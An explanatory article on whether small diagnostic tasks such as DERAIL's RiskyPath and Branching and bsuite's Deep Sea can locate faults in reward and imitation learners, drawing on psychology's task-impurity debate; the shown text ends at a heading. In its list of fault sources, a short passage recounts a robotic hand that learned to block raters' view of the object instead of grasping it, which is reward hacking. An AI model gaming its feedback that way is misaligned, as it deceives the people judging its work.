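# Can isolated diagnostic tasks show which component of a reward learner fails?

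## What is a reward learner, and what is a diagnostic task?

A reward learner is an algorithm that infers a reward function, a numerical score for what people want, from human data, usually to train an agent on that score. The data may be demonstrations, such as recorded taxi journeys, or judgements about which of two video clips shows the better behaviour. An imitation learner learns from demonstrations how to act, with or without inferring a reward. Engineers use both where people can perform a task or recognise when it is done well, but nobody can write down a formula for doing it well. The best-known use of reward learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of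 the time.

These learners have many parts, and a trained agent's bad behaviour seldom shows which part to repair. A diagnostic task is a small environment that tests one facet of a learner and leaves out other difficulties, in the hope that a failure will reveal the faulty part. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first suite of such tasks for reward and imitation learners.

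### States, actions and rewards

EarlyTerm, one task in that suite, has three states, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the agent takes one of two actions at each time step. In state 0, both actions lead to state 1. In state 1, one action leads back to state 0 and the other leads to state 2, where the episode ends. If the agent never reaches state 2, the episode stops after ten steps, a limit called the horizon.

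The reward is a number that the environment attaches to each step. It is always +1 in EarlyTerm+ and always −1 in EarlyTerm−. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. The best behaviour in one version is the worst in the other. Starting from state 0, an agent that moves back and forth for all ten steps gets a return of 10 in EarlyTerm+ and −10 in EarlyTerm−, while an agent that leaves as soon as it can gets 2 and −2.

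A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions. In EarlyTerm the only thing about it that matters is how often it takes the exit from state 1. In general a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$, and researchers rank policies by expected return, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define in a way that comes to

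$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that the reward function $r$ gives at step $t$, $T$ is the horizon, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards (the sums above use $\gamma = 1$). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known $r$ and uses a procedure called the policy optimiser to search for a policy with a high $G$. A reward learner must first learn $r$.

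### How the main learners work

Behavioural cloning doesn't use a reward. It uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action in each demonstrated state. Its usual weakness, as Ho and Ermon note in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the agent to a state the expert never visited, where it has no training data, so another mistake becomes more likely.

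Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from observed behaviour, but many rewards can fit the same behaviour. If a demonstrator moves back and forth between states 0 and 1, the reward could be +1 everywhere, +50 everywhere, or present only in state 0. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes all behaviour equally good. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem "inherently ill-posed". Every IRL method needs some rule for choosing among the rewards that fit.

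Many later methods take their rule from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that a demonstrator follows a trajectory $\tau$, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, with probability

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp R(\tau),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and a higher reward makes a trajectory exponentially likelier, which leaves room for demonstrators who are good but imperfect. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a road's speed limit or its number of lanes. Fitting raises the weight of a feature that turns up more often in the demonstrations than the model predicts, lowers it in the opposite case, and stops when the counts match. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh.

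That formula is exact only when the outcome of each action is certain. For random outcomes, they had to assume that the randomness hardly affects behaviour. Maximum causal entropy IRL drops this assumption. It picks the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's feature counts. Causal entropy measures how random each action is, given only what the agent could have observed by then. Gleave and Toyer show why this matters with a gamble that is equally likely to end in a reward of 1 or −100. The older model treats the demonstrator as more or less able to choose the good outcome, for a penalty of log 2 (about 0.69), so it can rank the gamble above a slower route that is sure to earn the 1. The causal version uses the true odds of each outcome.

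Adversarial methods avoid solving a full reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), Ho and Ermon train two networks in turn. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the policy's, and the policy optimiser then shifts the policy towards pairs that the discriminator classes as the expert's. If all goes perfectly the discriminator ends up giving 0.5 for every pair. For that reason it is useless as a reward afterwards, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out. Their own method, AIRL, builds the discriminator around a reward:

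$$D = \frac{\exp f}{\exp f + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The term $g$ serves as the learned reward. The term $h$ is meant to absorb "shaping", an addition to the reward that leaves the best policy unchanged in the training environment but may alter it if the environment's dynamics change. Fu and colleagues proved that if the environment is deterministic, and both $g$ and the true reward depend only on the state, then at the optimum $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant.

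The remaining family learns from comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They modelled the chance that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ as

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum \hat r(\sigma^1)}{\exp \sum \hat r(\sigma^1) + \exp \sum \hat r(\sigma^2)},$$

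where each sum runs over the steps of the clip. A clip whose predicted total is one unit higher should thus win about 73% of the time. (They also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random.) Three processes run side by side: the policy optimiser trains the policy on the current estimate $\hat r$, the system picks pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour and sends them to a person, and supervised learning refits $\hat r$ to the answers. To pick the pairs, Christiano and colleagues trained several copies of $\hat r$ and asked about the clips on which the copies disagreed most. They admit that this was a crude method, and in some tasks it made the results worse.

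### Where a fault can lie

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF into those of the human feedback, those of the reward model and those of the policy, and add a few that come from training reward model and policy together. A somewhat finer list also takes in the learners that use demonstrations:

- The human data. Casper and colleagues recount a case in which people gave feedback on a simulated robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. They saw only flat renderings of the scene, and the hand learned to place itself in their line of sight to the object instead of reaching for it. Every later part of the learner could have worked perfectly with the same result.
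- The assumed model of the human. Suppose option A is always worth 1 to a rater. Option B is worth 10, but the rater recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise scores it 0. A then wins 60% of the comparisons and the formula above ranks it higher, although B is worth 4 on average even by the rater's own scores. (The example is again from Casper and colleagues.) *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) raises another mismatch: earlier work on fallible humans took the person's policy as fixed, whereas a person may still be learning the task.
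- The form of the reward function. A reward that depends only on the state cannot express a task in which the action itself earns the reward. A reward that depends on the action as well can express more, but Fu and colleagues found cases where it merely encouraged copying the expert and failed once the environment changed.
- The choice of queries and exploration. In preference learning the clips come from the current policy. If that policy never reaches some good state, nobody compares clips of it, and the predicted reward there stays a guess.
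- The policy optimiser. It can fail even on a perfect reward. Deep reinforcement learning is unstable, and its results often depend heavily on the random starting values of the network.
- The code. Gleave and Toyer describe a common slip in which an implementation implicitly gives zero reward to everything after the end of an episode. If the reward network can also output only positive numbers, ending an episode never pays. In EarlyTerm+ such a program would learn to shuttle for all ten steps whatever the demonstrations contained, and would get a perfect score. This is termination bias, the tendency of a learned reward to make an agent end or prolong episodes regardless of the task.

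Some entries on this list, such as the policy optimiser and the reward model, are components that an engineer could replace on their own. The assumed model of the human is harder to separate, because it affects how the learner interprets every piece of data. Researchers usually judge a learned reward indirectly, by training a policy on it and observing what the policy does. Most of these faults are therefore hard to tell apart from outside, because they all show up as a policy with a low return.

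### What makes a task diagnostic

Freire and colleagues set three criteria for their tasks. Isolation means that each task should test for a single capability, such as robustness to noise, or for the absence of a single known flaw, such as termination bias. Parsimony means that each task should be as simple as possible, so that many kinds of algorithm can run on it, and quickly enough to repeat the runs (they ran each algorithm with 15 random seeds). Coverage means that the whole suite should test a wide enough range of abilities that an algorithm which passes every task can be expected to do well on general tasks too.

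In one task, NoisyObs, the learner receives the agent's two coordinates alongside twenty numbers of pure noise and must find out which inputs matter. Another, Branching, gives a reward only for ten correct choices in a row between two options, which random behaviour achieves about once in a thousand episodes. The tasks' simple design also excludes the flaws in real human data, because the demonstrations came from an optimal expert policy and the comparisons from the true reward.

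Freire and colleagues liken diagnostic tasks to unit tests. A unit test runs one small piece of a program, such as a function that sorts a list, on known inputs and checks the output. An end-to-end test runs the whole program as a user would. The unit test is less realistic, but it is fast and reliable and it isolates failures. Diagnostic tasks are supposed to have the same advantages. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) had already made this comparison for bsuite, a set of small experiments for ordinary reinforcement learning agents.

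Comparing a diagnostic task to a unit test seems fair for speed and reliability, but less so for isolating failures. When a unit test of a sorting function fails, most of the rest of the program has not run, so the fault is very likely in that function or in the test. A diagnostic task is closer to an end-to-end test on a tiny input, because it runs the entire learner, including the reward model and policy optimiser, in a very small environment designed to pose a narrower set of difficulties. Osband and colleagues state that their experiments measure only an agent's observable behaviour in the environment and nothing internal to the agent, which lets them compare agents written in quite different ways.

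### Three claims from one failure

When a learner fails a diagnostic task, a researcher may conclude that it fails this task, that it lacks a capacity, or that a given component is at fault. A capacity is something a learner can do, such as explore or ignore noise, described without saying how the learner does it. An engineer with a broken learner wants localisation, which means attributing the failure to a component.

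A memory test in bsuite supports all three conclusions, each with different evidence. The agent sees a single bit at the first step and must reproduce it at the last, $N$ steps into the episode. Osband and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes at each of a range of lengths up to 100. One, an actor-critic agent with a recurrent network (which carries information from step to step), did well at every length up to 30 and was essentially at chance on longer episodes.

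We can show that this agent fails the longer versions with just a comparison to random guessing and enough runs to rule out bad luck. The claim that it cannot hold a bit for more than about 30 steps needs more evidence, because longer episodes differ in other ways. For instance, they contain more actions that have no effect on the reward, which could add noise to the training. The evidence favours memory as the explanation, because the same agent solves the shorter versions, which make nearly all the same demands, and its performance collapses at one length instead of declining gradually. Osband and colleagues attribute the cutoff to the training procedure, which passed error signals back through only 30 time steps. The scores don't show this limit, but they knew about it because they knew how the agent had been built. Doubling the limit and checking whether the cutoff moved would test their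 explanation further.

A reward learner's failure seldom matches one component so neatly. Suppose a learner should leave EarlyTerm− at once but instead moves back and forth until the episode ends. Termination bias would explain its bad return, but so would a policy optimiser that hardly ever tried the exit. Running EarlyTerm+ as well, as Freire and colleagues did, narrows the choice. Neuropsychologists have long used similar reversals between tasks, called double dissociations, to argue that the mind has separate parts. Even a well-established bias, however, could come from the zero reward after the episode ends, the sign of the network's output, or both together.

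Each claim therefore needs more evidence than the weaker one before it. Inferring a missing capacity from a failed task requires ruling out the task's other demands as the cause of the failure. Inferring a faulty component from a missing capacity requires knowing which parts of the learner produce that capacity, or finding out by intervention. It also assumes that some separable part produces it.

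## When has a single test found the fault?

The best evidence that one small task can locate a fault comes from cases where researchers could identify the flaw beforehand, or could remove it and rerun the task. The earliest good example concerns exploration in ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Deep Sea

Osband and colleagues set five conditions for an experiment in bsuite. It should target a key issue in reinforcement learning, remove confounding factors, push agents beyond their normal range, come in many sizes so that researchers can see how performance changes with difficulty, and run in under 30 minutes on an ordinary processor. Some experiments in the 2019 release cover more than one issue. The classic task of balancing a pole on a moving cart is labelled with three: basic learning, generalisation and credit assignment (working out which earlier action earned a reward). Deep Sea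 is labelled only with exploration.

Deep Sea is a grid of $N$ rows and $N$ columns. The agent starts in the top left corner, and at each step it drops one row and chooses whether to move left or right. Each move right incurs a penalty of $0.01/N$ and moves left have no penalty, but an agent that goes right at every step gets an extra reward of 1 at the end. The penalties discourage the best policy, whose return is 0.99. A policy that chooses at random finds the reward with probability $2^{-N}$, which is about one in a thousand on the smallest grid in the main experiment ($N = 10$) and one in $10^{15}$ on the largest ($N = 50$). The action that moves the agent right also varies randomly from cell to cell, so an agent can't succeed just by learning to favor one action.

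Osband and colleagues compared a standard deep Q-network (DQN) with a variant called Bootstrapped DQN. The standard DQN estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate, but acts at random 5% of the time. Bootstrapped DQN trains an ensemble of networks and uses it to estimate its own uncertainty and direct exploration. It did far better than the standard DQN on exploration, and only it could solve large grids, but the two agents scored almost the same on the rest of the suite. A generally better learner should also have pulled ahead on the tasks about noise and generalisation. Changing the ensemble size also suggests that the difference lies in exploration. Larger ensembles helped a little everywhere, but they helped most on exploration. The agent failed on large grids with fewer than ten networks and solved them reliably with more.

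O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, used Deep Sea to check a prediction about soft Q-learning, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value. The estimate is an average, and the method ignores how uncertain that average is. To show why this should cause trouble, they gave an example with a single decision, repeated many times. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, and all the other actions except action 2 give slightly less. Action 2 always gives the same reward, which is equally likely beforehand to be 2 or −2, so trying it once reveals which. That try loses 3 relative to the best choice if the reward is −2 and nothing if it is 2, for an average loss of 1.5. But soft Q-learning values action 2 at its average of 0, and so tries it less often than any of the safe actions.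 The more safe actions there are, the longer it takes to find out what action 2 gives.

Their alternative, K-learning, is a close relative. It also chooses actions by exponentiated values, but it adds a bonus to the expected reward,

$$\frac{\sigma^2 \beta}{2\, n(s,a)},$$

where $n(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, $\sigma$ is a constant, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy favours high values. K-learning also changes $\beta$ on a fixed schedule. On Deep Sea it scaled to large grids, and soft Q-learning did not.

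The first version of this experiment used no neural networks. Both methods started from the same prior over rewards and transitions and computed their values exactly, so neither a poor fit nor an unstable policy optimiser can explain the difference. The result held when O'Donoghue and colleagues repeated the experiment with small neural networks, although K-learning then also had an ensemble of 20 networks to estimate uncertainty. They did not test the bonus and the schedule separately, but the bonus is the likelier cause because, unlike the schedule, it depends on how often the agent has tried an action.

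### The design of DERAIL

Freire and colleagues brought this approach to reward and imitation learners in 2020 with DERAIL, a suite of ten tasks if the EarlyTerm pair counts as two. They tested two maximum entropy methods, behavioural cloning, three implementations of GAIL, two of AIRL, and the preference learner of Christiano and colleagues. For comparison, they also ran PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that receives the true reward. Most PPO runs came close to expert performance, so a standard policy optimiser can generally solve the tasks when given the true reward.

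Each of an algorithm's 15 runs lasted 500,000 steps. The learners that use demonstrations also received 500,000 steps of expert behaviour, which makes a shortage of data an unlikely reason for failure. To compare tasks, Freire and colleagues rescaled each policy's expected return $G(\pi)$ as

$$\text{score} = \frac{G(\pi) - G(\text{random})}{G(\text{expert}) - G(\text{random})},$$

so that random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 1. A policy that does worse than random gets a negative score. In tasks with discrete states they computed the expected return exactly, and elsewhere they averaged 1,000 episodes.

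DERAIL compares the algorithms without tuning them and leaves most settings at their defaults. This saves computation and prevents anyone from favouring one algorithm by tuning it more, but it also means that an algorithm may fail because its default learning rate doesn't suit a tiny environment. A low score in DERAIL is therefore weak evidence of a design flaw on its own. For RiskyPath, there is a good deal of other evidence of a design flaw.

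### RiskyPath

RiskyPath poses the gamble that Gleave and Toyer use as their example. From state 0, the agent can take the safe route through state 1 to the goal, state 2 (reward 1), or a gamble that leads straight to the goal half of the time and otherwise to state 3 (reward −100). If we count each reward once, on arrival, the safe route has an expected return of 1 and the gamble has

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-100) = -49.5.$$

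The episode lasts five steps, and an agent that reaches state 2 or state 3 stays there and collects the reward at each remaining step. Counting the start as the first step, the safe route earns 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The gamble arrives one step sooner, so it earns 4 if it succeeds and −400 if it fails. Its average is −198, so an agent that understood the odds would take the safe route.

The obvious way to extend maximum entropy IRL to random environments is to multiply each trajectory's weight, the exponential of its return, by the probability of the outcomes along the way. For the three direct trajectories the weights are:

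| Trajectory | Return | Probability of its outcomes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 3 | 1 | $e^{3} \approx 20.1$ |
| Gamble, lucky | 4 | ½ | $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{4} \approx 27.3$ |
| Gamble, unlucky | −400 | ½ | $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-400} \approx 0$ |

Among these three, the model predicts the lucky gamble 58% of the time and the unlucky one almost never. No agent could behave that way because, as Gleave and Toyer point out, if a step has probability $\epsilon$, no policy can make a trajectory containing that step more likely than $\epsilon$. The older model has no such limit, so a high enough return can bring the trajectory's predicted probability arbitrarily close to 1.

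Maximum causal entropy IRL differs from the older method in how it averages over luck. The older method exponentiates the returns first and then averages, while the causal method averages the values of the possible outcomes first. For the gamble this gives

$$\text{older: } \log\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}e^{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-400}\right) \approx 3.31, \qquad \text{causal: } \tfrac{1}{2}(4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-400) = -198.$$

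The safe route is worth 3 under both methods, so the gamble is worth more than the safe route under the older method and far less under the causal one.

This harms the learner even when the demonstrations contain no gambling, because the learner matches averages. In this experiment, both methods learned a reward that depends only on the state, so they try to reproduce how often the expert visits each state. An expert on the safe route spends one step in state 1 and three in state 2. A demonstrator would have the same averages if it gambled in half of all episodes and always got lucky (no steps in state 1, four in state 2), and waited an extra step in state 1 in the other half (two steps in each). Under the older model, this mixture can explain the expert's behaviour, because the model lets the demonstrator choose whether the gamble succeeds. A real policy that gambled in half of its episodes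 would end up in state 3 in a quarter of them. The expert never visited state 3, so the causal model rules the mixture out.

The scores matched this prediction. Freire and colleagues found that maximum entropy IRL did badly on RiskyPath and maximum causal entropy IRL did well, using implementations of both from the same software library. The other learners in the comparison, which use individual state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories, also avoided the problem.

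Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey had predicted this problem ten years earlier, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). They explained that the earlier maximum entropy approach treats all information about future states as available in advance, so it doesn't suit settings where the agent sees outcomes only after acting. They introduced the causal version to fix this. RiskyPath is a simplification of an example in Ziebart's thesis from the same year. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) lists the problem among the main theoretical drawbacks of maximum entropy IRL.

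A later experiment on a neighbouring problem makes it less likely that the older method failed because of an unrelated bug in its code. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is about learning which places a demonstrator avoids, rather than what the demonstrator seeks. Its grid environment ignores the agent's action with an adjustable probability and moves the agent to a random neighbouring cell instead. The non-causal methods worked when that probability was low and failed as it rose. This pattern fits the theory, in which causal and non-causal methods coincide when nothing is random and diverge as randomness grows, but there is no particular reason for an unrelated bug to produce it.

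RiskyPath therefore locates a fault in the assumed model of the demonstrator, which an engineer can fix by replacing one formula. The test confirmed a flaw that specialists already knew about, so its practical use is to check whether a new learner, or a new implementation of an old one, has the same flaw.

### Branching and three attempted repairs

The preference learner's trouble with Branching is closer to what an engineer faces, because nobody had proved what was wrong. A single wrong choice among the ten leads to a dead end with no reward. Learners with demonstrations can copy the expert's path, but the preference learner has to discover it, and Freire and colleagues found that it scored lower than the learners with demonstrations. That comparison is poor evidence about the cause, since the two groups differ in their data, reward models and training procedures.

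A rough calculation suggests that finding the path once is not the main obstacle. A run of 500,000 steps contains 50,000 episodes of ten steps, and a policy that always chose at random would complete the path in about 49 of them. But only episodes that the learner submits for comparison affect the predicted reward. Freire and colleagues note that the learner must reach the goal several times before the prediction changes much.

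Freire and colleagues suspected a feedback loop between the policy and the queries drawn from it. Suppose the policy first reaches a very good state halfway through training. The predicted reward there is still unreliable, and probably lower than the prediction for some moderately good state seen earlier. The policy optimiser then steers the policy away from the new state, so no further clips of it reach the comparisons and the prediction is never corrected. They had also noticed that the learner's results varied less between seeds when a task contained more randomness, which would fit a shortage of varied clips.

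If this explanation is right, more varied clips should help. Three changes were meant to make them more varied, and one was to lower the policy's learning rate. A new policy behaves almost at random and becomes more predictable as it learns, so slower learning keeps the clips varied for longer.

Another change was to make the policy epsilon-greedy, with epsilon set to 0.1, while it collected episodes for comparison. The agent then took a random action at one step in ten. This was the most direct of the three changes because it altered the queries themselves.

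The last was a novelty bonus from random network distillation. One network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to predict its outputs. Large prediction errors mark unfamiliar situations, and the policy earns extra reward for visiting them. Freire and colleagues trained the second network only on episodes that they had submitted for comparison. The bonus therefore favoured behaviour that was rare in those episodes, even if the policy had often produced it in other episodes.

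All three raised the return on Branching, though the slower policy raised it only modestly. The epsilon-greedy version was the most stable, and on every task it did about as well as the original learner or much better. The novelty bonus did poorly on Parabola, where the agent has to trace a curve, and on ProcGoal, where it has to walk to a nearby goal on a large grid. Freire and colleagues think it explored too much in these large state spaces. A benchmark with one overall score would have combined this loss with the gain on Branching, and an engineer might have concluded that the bonus did very little.

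The epsilon-greedy version succeeded with only occasional random actions, which can rescue a policy that is nearly right or still undecided but can't find a long path from scratch. With two actions, a random step picks the one the policy disfavours half of the time, so each step departs from the policy with a probability of 5%. A policy that has nine of the ten choices right would complete the path in about 3% of episodes ($0.05 \times 0.95^9$), but one that has all ten wrong would complete it in about one in $10^{13}$. DQN also used epsilon-greedy exploration, and it failed Deep Sea. Branching is also easier than it looks, because its specification makes the same action right at all ten points, so any general drift towards that action makes success more likely. Deep Sea prevents this by assigning actions randomly.

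So the repairs probably addressed a loss of variety in the queries, which is a narrower fault than an inability to explore. The LargestSum scores also support this reading. An episode there consists of a single decision, so there is no path to discover, yet the epsilon-greedy version and the novelty bonus both improved the results. Freire and colleagues suggest that the comparisons became better balanced between the possible answers. They did not report how varied the clips were before and after each change, which would have tested the explanation more directly.

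### Why these cases are convincing

A failed test is evidence for a particular fault only if the fault makes that failure more likely than the rival explanations do. In RiskyPath, the obvious rivals are unsuitable default settings, too little training and a bad reward signal in the demonstrations. Any of these should also have hurt the causal method, but it passed. The first Deep Sea comparison also rules out rival explanations. It uses exact computation, which eliminates the neural network and its training as possible causes before the experiment starts.

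It also matters that the prediction came first, because a researcher who looks for a reason after seeing a failure can usually find several that fit. Ziebart and colleagues predicted which method should fail, which should pass and in what kind of environment a decade before DERAIL. The explanation for the failure on Branching came afterwards, so it started with much less support. Most of its credibility comes from the repairs, which act on different steps of training but were all meant to vary the queries.

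I would put the evidence for RiskyPath well ahead of the evidence for Branching on these grounds.

### What researchers use such tests for now

These results are several years old, and many of the algorithms are older. The software package seals (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020, *seals User Guide*) includes the DERAIL tasks and versions of standard benchmarks with unintended clues about the reward removed, such as the point at which an episode ends. According to the software index ecosyste.ms, nobody updated the package's code between September 2023 and June 2025.

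Researchers still use Deep Sea to test new exploration methods. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) presents an agent that expresses its uncertainty by randomly reweighting past data and mixing in invented data points, which lets it explore with one network instead of an ensemble. It solved grids up to $N = 50$, and the experience it needed grew roughly as $N^{1.45}$. Another method, Bayesian DQN, did not solve the task, and here too a theoretical argument accompanies the failure. Bayesian DQN represents uncertainty only in the last layer of its network, which Vashishtha argues misses uncertainty about the features that earlier layers compute for unvisited states.

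Memory tests have also compared nearly identical agents. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) includes a T-maze, a task in which the agent must remember an early cue to choose the correct turn later. Every memory design it compared scored a perfect 1.000 on all three seeds. The main agent without its memory scored 0.486 lower. Removing the memory made no consistent difference in one of the paper's other environments, so the loss in the maze was not just a general penalty for removing part of the agent. The maze results show that the agent needs some form of memory for this task, but they can't show which design is best because every design reached the maximum score.

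Engineers use even simpler tasks to debug code. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists twelve places where a failure can start, including the reward, the observations, the simulator and the deployment pipeline. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, the guide to a current software library, offers a series of "probe environments" that add one demand at a time. In the simplest, the agent always sees the same observation, and its value network, which predicts future reward, has to learn to give it a value of 1. Later probes make the reward depend on the observation, then delay it so that discounting matters, then make it depend on the action. The guide gives a diagnosis for each failure, such as a problem with the value network's loss or the policy's updates.

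AgileRL's probes come closer to unit testing than DERAIL does, if the engineer runs them in order. If an agent passes the first two and fails when the reward arrives late, discounting is a sensible place to look. The diagnoses become vaguer as more parts have to work together. AgileRL lists the overall algorithm, the batching of data and the hyperparameters as possible causes of failure on the probe where the right action depends on the observation. PyTorch's *Debugging RL* claims only that toy problems with known best returns will reveal extreme bugs.

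AgileRL now has probes for language models too. In one, the model reads a digit and must produce another digit determined by a fixed rule. The reward is positive if the right digit appears anywhere in the output, so a model that always printed 1, 2 and 3 would get the full reward without reading the input. Some of the accompanying scripts require an exact match during evaluation, which would catch this.

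Most recent tests of AI agents measure capacities rather than the agent's internal parts. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) adapts the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person must notice that a hidden sorting rule has changed. The agent has several tools that do the same job under different names and must discover from successes and failures which of them currently works. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) generates new tasks near the boundary between what an agent passes and fails, and uses the results to profile its strengths. In *ComponentBench* (2026), whose title mentions diagnosing "component-level failures", the components are parts of the computer interface that the agent has to operate.

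*SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots using a video-language model as the only source of reward, takes a different approach to finding faults. It compares the predicted rewards with the true ones along the robot's trajectories. The researchers also reviewed 100 recorded attempts by hand and sorted the failures by cause.

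## What else does a single-facet task measure?

DERAIL's first criterion, isolation, requires each task to test one thing. No task can meet it fully, because a learner needs several abilities to earn any score. In NoisyObs the learner must ignore the noise, but it must also explore the grid, learn a reward for the central cell and train a policy that goes there and stays. Psychologists use the term task impurity for this problem, in which a task meant to measure one capacity also draws on others. They have studied it for decades in tests of memory and self-control, and their remedies and the objections to those remedies carry over quite well to reward learners.

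### Tests of executive function

Executive functions are general-purpose abilities, such as holding back a habitual response, that regulate other mental processes, so any test of them also requires vision, language or some other skill. In *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000) draw on work by Burgess (1997) to argue that a low score on a single executive test does not necessarily mean poor executive function. For example, the typical error in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is to keep using a sorting rule after it has changed. Clinicians often read this as an inability to shift between rules, but Miyake and colleagues cite evidence that a weakness in verbal short-term memory can lead to the same error, because the person loses track of the current rule.

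Sometimes the usual label for a test is wrong. Psychologists commonly measure planning with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a person moves a stack of disks from peg to peg. Miyake and colleagues gave it to 137 students, along with simpler tests of three executive functions. The number of moves a student needed was related to inhibition, the ability to suppress a dominant response. Adding the other two functions did not significantly improve the prediction.

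Miyake and colleagues explain this by how people usually play. Most people don't plan far ahead and pick the move that makes the disks look more like the goal, so they have trouble when the right move makes the disks look less like it. In the best solutions to the two puzzles, 33% of the moves involved temporarily blocking the peg where the disks had to end up, but 68% of the students' first errors came on such moves. The researchers expect that people who worked through a series of subgoals would rely less on inhibition and more on working memory. What a task measures thus depends partly on how someone attempts it. This is a problem for a suite that gives the same task to algorithms as different as behavioural cloning and GAIL.

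### How much one failure tells us

A small calculation shows how much impurity matters. Suppose a task depends on three components, A, B and C. Each is faulty with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and the learner fails if any of them is faulty. The designer built the task to test A. The learner fails with probability $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$, so

$$P(A \text{ faulty} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.1}{0.271} \approx 0.37.$$

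Given the failure, a fault in A is nearly four times as likely as before, but the same is true of B and of C. The three probabilities add up to more than 1 because two components can be faulty at once. An engineer who always repaired A after a failure would be repairing a working component 63% of the time.

We can add a control task that uses B and C but not A. If the learner fails the first task but passes the control, B and C work and A must be faulty. Unfortunately, this happens after only 30% of first-task failures. After the other 70%, the learner fails the control too. A fault in B or C then fully explains the first failure, so the probability of a fault in A returns to 0.1, its value before the first task.

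### Several tasks for one capacity

Instead of a control, the engineer could use a second task that also needs A but otherwise depends on different components, D and E. If the learner fails both, either A is faulty or two separate faults have coincided. With the same numbers,

$$P(A \text{ faulty} \mid \text{both failures}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.19^2} \approx 0.75.$$

Miyake and colleagues used a statistical version of this idea. They chose several dissimilar tasks for each capacity and estimated a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that accounts for what the tasks have in common. A person's score on task $j$ is modelled as

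$$x_j = \lambda_j F + u_j,$$

where $F$ is the capacity, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the task depends on it, and $u_j$ covers everything else, including measurement error. If the $u_j$ of different tasks are unrelated, only $F$ can make people who do well on one task tend to do well on the others. Researchers can therefore estimate it from the correlations between tasks.

The study examined three capacities: shifting between tasks, updating the contents of working memory, and inhibition. The correlations between the three latent variables ranged from 0.42 to 0.63. A model with three correlated capacities fitted the scores significantly better than a model with one general capacity or a model with three uncorrelated ones.

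The weak point is the assumption about $u_j$. If all the tasks share some other demand, it ends up in $F$ as well. Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The common factor of executive functions*, argue that this has happened with speed. They gave people nine executive tasks and scored each one by drift rate, which uses response times and errors to estimate how quickly a person gathers evidence for a decision. A single common factor accounted for nearly everything the nine tasks shared. They also measured speed separately, using three very simple tasks with few executive demands, and this measure fully explained the common factor.

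Löffler and colleagues call the fit of their final model only "almost acceptable", and scoring every task by the speed of gathering evidence may have favoured this result. But the three-factor model isn't stable either. Karr and colleagues' 2018 review, *The unity and diversity of executive functions*, covered 46 samples with 9,756 people and found that the best-supported number of factors varied between studies and age groups.

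In reward learners, the policy optimiser is the counterpart to general speed. A learner usually uses the same one for every task in a suite, so a poor optimiser can lower all its scores together. In the calculation above, if the second task shares B as well as A, the probability that A is faulty after two failures falls from 0.75 to 0.50, and B is equally likely to be faulty. Adding more tasks that need both A and B can't distinguish a fault in A from a fault in B. In DERAIL, PPO scores well with the true reward, which is some evidence that the optimiser works, although a learned reward that keeps changing during training is harder to optimise than a fixed one.

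### Controls and noise

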